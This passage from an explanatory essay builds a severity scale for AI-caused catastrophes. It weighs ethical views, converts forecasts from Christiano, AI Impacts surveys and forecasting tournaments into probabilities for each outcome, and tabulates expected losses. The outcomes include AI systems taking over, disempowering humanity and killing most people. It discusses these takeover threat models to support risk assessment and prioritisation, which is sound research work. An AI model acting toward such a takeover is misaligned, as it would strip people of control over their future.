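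This requires all the views to measure loss in the same unit, and the view with the largest numbers then tends to determine the result. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that only people alive now matter and 1 per cent confident in the total view, with 10²⁴ future lives at stake. The total view contributes 10²² lives to the expected loss from extinction, over a trillion times as much as the view they are almost certain is true. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that the numbers can also grow without limit under other views. A view that gives extra weight to suffering is one example, and it may support the opposite conclusion.

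One possible remedy is to rescale the views so that their scores vary by the same amount across the available options, which gives views held with equal confidence equal influence. Views that assign very large numbers then no longer dominate automatically, but adding an eighth case to the list could change the result. Mogensen also warns that mixing views tends to produce pessimism about human survival. Some views treat inequality as bad in itself and others ignore it, but he knows of no plausible view that treats it as good. Giving weight to both kinds of view can therefore only lower the value of a future that contains inequality.

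Another approach is to prefer outcomes that leave people able to change course. People could still correct their mistakes after the cyberattack, the pandemic and probably the collapse, but not in cases 4, 5 and 6. This gives even someone who thinks comfort matters most a reason to give the comfortable takeover a high severity grade, because if they are wrong, nobody could fix the mistake. Ord (2020) likewise concludes in Appendix B of *The Precipice* that we must prevent extinction, even after allowing for theories on which it might not matter.

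Rozendal, however, argues that the value of keeping options open is neither clearly positive nor large, because later generations might use their freedom to create something terrible. This is a fair objection to ranking outcomes only by whether they keep options open, but that criterion still seems a good way to break ties, such as the one between cases 3 and 5. A published scale should probably present the order of cases 4, 3, 2 and 1 as fairly secure, mark case 5 as disputed, and list the weights beside any weighted average.

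### Could the scale excuse harm done today?

Critics fear that a scale with extinction at the top will give powerful people a reason to neglect present suffering, or even to cause it. The 60 deaths in case 1 and the applicants whom biased hiring software turns away can seem negligible beside 10²⁴ future lives. The arithmetic can also seem to justify atrocities. With that many lives at stake, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion saves a billion lives in expectation. A ruler could claim that a reduction of that size justifies causing the pandemic in case 2, which kills 800 million people, even though the reduction would be too small for anyone to measure.

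One reply is that ranking outcomes doesn't settle what anyone may do to avoid the worse ones. Most people agree that five deaths are worse than one, but they think it wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Someone who judges actions only by their results can't give this reply, but they can argue that a firm rule against killing for the sake of a glorious future would have better results, because nobody could know a probability that small and leaders who killed for that reason have a terrible record.

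Ranking present harms as less severe doesn't necessarily mean neglecting them. A lesser harm that is happening now and is cheap to prevent may deserve money before a worse one that nobody knows how to reduce. Some measures, such as making developers report incidents, help with both kinds of harm. But an agency with a single team of inspectors still has to choose where to send them, and a scale that makes present harms look trivial could affect that choice.

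Extinction ranks first even when only people now alive count, so campaigners against it can make most of their argument by pointing to 8 billion deaths, without relying on the enormous numbers. That also leaves the ruler in case 2 without an excuse. As a further safeguard, whoever builds the scale can require anyone who proposes a safety measure to grade the harm the measure itself would do and say who would suffer it.

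## Attaching probabilities to each level of harm

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an outcome needs to know how likely it is as well as how severe it would be. Multiplying the severity of each level by its probability requires a separate probability for each level. Most published probabilities cover several levels at once, and many overlap, so anyone who copies them into a scale will probably count some futures twice.

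### Turning a list of guesses into a partition

In 2023 Paul Christiano published his best guesses about how badly AI might turn out. He gave a 22 per cent chance that AI systems take over, with 15 points for systems that humans build and 7 for later systems that AI builds. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI that can make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of those points, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, for 9. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within that period, including 15 points for other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

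These eight figures overlap, so adding them all gives 145 per cent. Christiano's total is 46 per cent, the sum of the 22, the 9 and the 15. The 11 per cent for people dying in a takeover is already part of the 22 per cent for takeovers, so adding it as well would wrongly raise the total to 57 per cent.

The outcomes on the scale must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will happen. Christiano didn't state a probability for a takeover that most people survive, but it follows by subtraction.

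| Outcome | Probability | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most people die | 11% | Stated |
| Takeover, and most people survive | 11% | 22 − 11 |
| Most people die without a takeover | 9% | Stated |
| Another irreversible mistake | 15% | Stated |
| None of these | 54% | 100 − 46 |

The rows don't match the test cases exactly. The second row is closest to case 5, the comfortable takeover, but it also includes takeovers that kill a third of humanity or leave the survivors miserable. It probably also includes some that eventually kill most people, because the 22 per cent covers takeovers "some day further down the line", while deaths count only if they happen within ten years.

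"Most people die" isn't extinction either, although Christiano relabels the 9 per cent as "additional extinction probability" when he adds up his total. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover has about a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction, which can be used to split the first row. A quarter of Christiano's 22 per cent chance of takeover is 5.5 per cent, so about half of the row would be extinction and the other half mass death with some survivors. Combining the two guesses is risky because Christiano and Greenblatt may not have had the same kind of takeover in mind.

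Christiano warned readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another. His 2023 figures are also out of date. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The 2023 figures are still a useful worked example because few people have published so many probabilities that fit together.

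### Which level does a future belong to?

The same century could contain a cyberattack like case 1, a pandemic like case 2 and then a takeover. To keep the levels from overlapping, an assessor can assign each possible future to the worst level it reaches. Forecasters then estimate the chance of an outcome at least as bad as each level, and the assessor subtracts the estimate for the next level up to get the probability of each level alone. If someone gives a 30 per cent chance that AI kills at least a million people in some disaster and a 4 per cent chance that it kills at least a tenth of humanity, the level between those two thresholds gets 26 per cent.

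This works for death tolls, which have a natural order, but not for cases 4, 5 and 6, whose order people dispute. Those cases are easier to sort by the condition humanity ends up in, so a dictatorship whose own AI systems later overthrow it counts as a takeover. The rule also hides bounded harms along the way, so the assessor should separately record how many of these to expect.

Multiplying the chances of avoiding each disaster can also give the wrong answer. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the disasters may overlap or share causes, which would make the multiplication invalid. Suppose someone gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each of extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. Multiplying gives a 73 per cent chance of avoiding all three. The true figure could be as low as 70 per cent, if no two of the disasters can happen together, or as high as 90 per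 cent, if they always happen together.

The probabilities of a series of steps can be multiplied if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity by listing four ways it might not: the technology stalls, humanity bans it, AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has an even chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. They count outcomes other than extinction as destruction, so to get a probability for each outcome, an assessor has to multiply this figure by the chance of that outcome given destruction.

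### One question about two outcomes

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its best-known question asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who answers 10 per cent could have either case 4 or case 5 in mind, and the answer would not show which.

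*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which had three versions of this question. Each participant saw one version, chosen at random.

| What causes the extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
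| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The first version covers any disaster caused by AI advances, including a war fought with obedient AI weapons. The second covers only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, so it should get the lower answer, yet its median was twice as high. The chance of disaster from obedient AI therefore can't be estimated by subtracting the second median from the first, which would give minus 5 per cent.

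Each participant saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because with samples of this size, chance alone would produce such a wide gap between the means less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a cause may bring a particular story to mind and make it seem more likely. Some participants may also have misread the second version as asking what would happen *if* humans couldn't control AI.

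The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent when more than half of participants answer 10 per cent or more. That share ranged from 41 to 51 per cent across the versions.

Participants also divided 100 percentage points among several possible long-run effects of AI that can outperform humans at every task. They gave "extremely bad" effects, with human extinction as the example, an average of 9 per cent. That is well below the averages in the table, even though participants were asked to assume that such AI would exist, which should have raised their answers. Having to assign points to other outcomes as well may have made people more careful. The 2022 results are less clear because the gap was smaller, with averages of 14 per cent for extremely bad effects and 15.7 per cent for the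 general question about extinction or disempowerment. Even so, asking people to divide 100 points among the levels of a scale ensures that their probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the researchers gave the outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave it at least 25 per cent. If two in every hundred researchers had answered 5 per cent instead of 10, the combined median would have fallen below 10 per cent again.

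Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a little far, since most of the researchers take the risk seriously, but no single number represents their views well.

The survey also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers don't measure severity alone, because a scenario may deserve concern for being terrible or for being likely. An assessor who used them as severity grades would rank the spread of false information as worse than powerful AI with badly set goals.

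### Separate questions for catastrophe and extinction

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did better, because its forecasters estimated the risk of extinction separately from the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. These were the median forecasts for AI-caused disasters by 2100.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
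|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, mainly because they thought an AI catastrophe was more likely. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would wipe out humanity. The groups differed much less on this, at about 25 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters.

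Subtracting the median for extinction from the median for catastrophe doesn't reliably give the median for a catastrophe that some people survive, so we can't conclude that the experts gave that outcome 9 per cent. Suppose three forecasters give catastrophe 2, 10 and 12 per cent, and give extinction 1, 0 and 11 per cent. The medians are 10 and 1, which differ by 9 percentage points. But the forecasters' own figures for a catastrophe with survivors are 1, 10 and 1 per cent, with a median of 1. Whoever runs a survey should subtract each person's extinction figure from their catastrophe figure before taking the median.

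The medians also don't show that forecasters disagreed very widely. With seven people who answered zero excluded, the middle 90 per cent of forecasts of extinction by AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

### The 2026 update

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from May and June 2026 by the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The lowest level of harm in these questions is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. If one happens, experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that it comes by 2035 and a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031.

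Case 1, the cyberattack with 60 deaths, would meet the threshold of 50 deaths. The experts' figures imply about a 16 per cent chance of such an event by 2031. Saeri's Delphi panel gave a higher chance, 21.5 per cent, to catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, although its threshold was a million deaths. The panel also counted gradual and non-lethal harm, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Putting them on one scale would wrongly suggest that large disasters are more likely than small ones.

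The panel's higher level of harm is the same as the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. Forecasters answered separately for slow AI progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
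| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute calls this a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

These figures combine the pandemic in case 2 with collapse and with extinction, so they can't be compared with the tournament's 3 per cent. To use them, an assessor needs the probability of each kind of progress. With a 30 per cent chance of rapid progress and a 70 per cent chance of slow progress, the risk by 2100 would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 per cent. Progress might also fall somewhere in between, which this calculation leaves out.

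The Forecasting Research Institute's 23 per cent figure for the rapid scenario is unsuitable for this purpose because it isn't the probability of that scenario. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute originally reported it as one, then corrected the description after readers objected. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world of 2030. That predicted share can be very different from the scenario's probability. If everyone were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" and 77 per cent "slow", the chance that most of the panel would choose "rapid" would be zero.

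None of these questions covers case 5 or case 6. The closest is how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight that are now democracies will have become authoritarian by then. The experts did not have to estimate whether those regimes would last, so their forecasts can't be turned into a probability of permanent dictatorship.

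### Expected loss at each level

With a partition and a loss for each outcome, the rest is multiplication:

expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

where p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, L₁ is the share of the future's value that it destroys, and so on. The share has to be measured against the future humanity would have if none of the listed outcomes happened. Measuring it against F, the expected value of the future before the catastrophe, would count some losses twice, because F already allows for the other catastrophes.

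The next table combines Christiano's probabilities with invented figures for the share of value each outcome would destroy. A takeover that kills most people is assumed to destroy everything of value. Mass death without a takeover destroys half, because the survivors may recover. The average irreversible mistake also destroys half. A takeover that most people survive destroys 20 per cent if the AI systems do nearly as well with the universe as humans would have, 95 per cent if they do almost nothing good with it, and 50 per cent if the result is in between.

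| Outcome | Probability | Expected loss, mild (20%) | Expected loss, middle (50%) | Expected loss, harsh (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, most die | 11% | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Takeover, most survive | 11% | 2.2 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Most die without a takeover | 9% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Another irreversible mistake | 15% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total, as a percentage of the future's value | | 25.2 | 28.5 | 33.5 |

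The takeover that most people survive ranks last of the four outcomes under the mild assumption about how much of the future it destroys, and almost first under the harsh one. It ranks above mass death without a takeover if it destroys more than 41 per cent of the future, and above the other irreversible mistakes if it destroys more than 68 per cent.

The choice of value also affects which projects look worthwhile. Suppose one project reduces the chance of every kind of takeover by a tenth. Another leaves the chance of a takeover unchanged but gives AI systems some reason to spare people, so half of the deadly takeovers become survivable.

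| Project | Gain, mild value | Gain, harsh value |
|---|---|---|
| Make takeovers a tenth less likely | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Make half of the deadly takeovers survivable | 4.4 | 0.3 |

The second project is worth more than three times as much as the first under the mild value for case 5, but the first is worth almost eight times as much as the second under the harsh value. Two funders who agreed on every probability could therefore support different projects because they disagree about how bad case 5 is.

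In the harsh column, the second project looks nearly useless, even though it would save hundreds of millions of lives in expectation. Direct losses therefore need their own table here too. Christiano's 20 per cent chance that most people die implies at least 800 million expected deaths, as many as in the case 2 pandemic.

The ranking is less sensitive to general optimism or pessimism. Someone who thinks all of Christiano's probabilities of disaster are ten times too high would divide every expected loss by ten, which would leave the order the same but weaken the case for spending on these risks instead of on something else. For setting priorities among AI risks, arguing about whether deadly takeovers are more likely than survivable ones is more useful than arguing about the total probability of disaster.

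### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody can build a track record of forecasting human extinction. Forecasters can build one on nearer-term questions, but skill at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to predicting an AI takeover in 2070. AI Impacts' *FAQ* advises treating its survey's forecasts as rough estimates. It argues that they are still useful because policymakers have to act on some view of the future anyway, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

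Small changes in how a question is presented can greatly change the answers. When the tournament's organisers asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways, the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, and people who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave much lower estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also found significant framing effects in expert surveys. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, but did not give the same chance to all occupations being automatable until 2098.

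Who is asked can matter as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The survey adapted AI Impacts' general question, and the average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. People who go to an event on existential risk are likely to be worried about it already, but the slightly different wording and advances in AI since 2023 may also have contributed to the gap.

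Critics have made the same complaint about AI Impacts, with less justification. The group's invitations don't mention risk, and in 2023 the participants who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 per cent. But only 10 per cent of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

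Vague endpoints are a bigger problem for a severity scale, because they leave it unclear which level an answer belongs to. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential risk gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One put extinction alone below 10 per cent and thought disempowerment might not be bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like us were around. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives today.

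The time limits vary just as widely, from five years in the Delphi study to 2100 in the tournament and none in AI Impacts' general question. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade was above 10 per cent. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which could cut the period from ten years to about four. There is no reliable way to convert a ten-year forecast into a hundred-year one, because few people expect the risk to stay constant. If it did stay at 10 per cent in every decade, it would reach 65 per cent over a century.

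Forecasts also include guesses about what people will do. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to make governments act first. One of Hanania's readers points out that it would be a mistake to cite low forecasts as a reason not to regulate AI, since the forecasters may have been counting on regulation. A survey can avoid this problem by asking for separate probabilities with and without new policies, as the Delphi study did.
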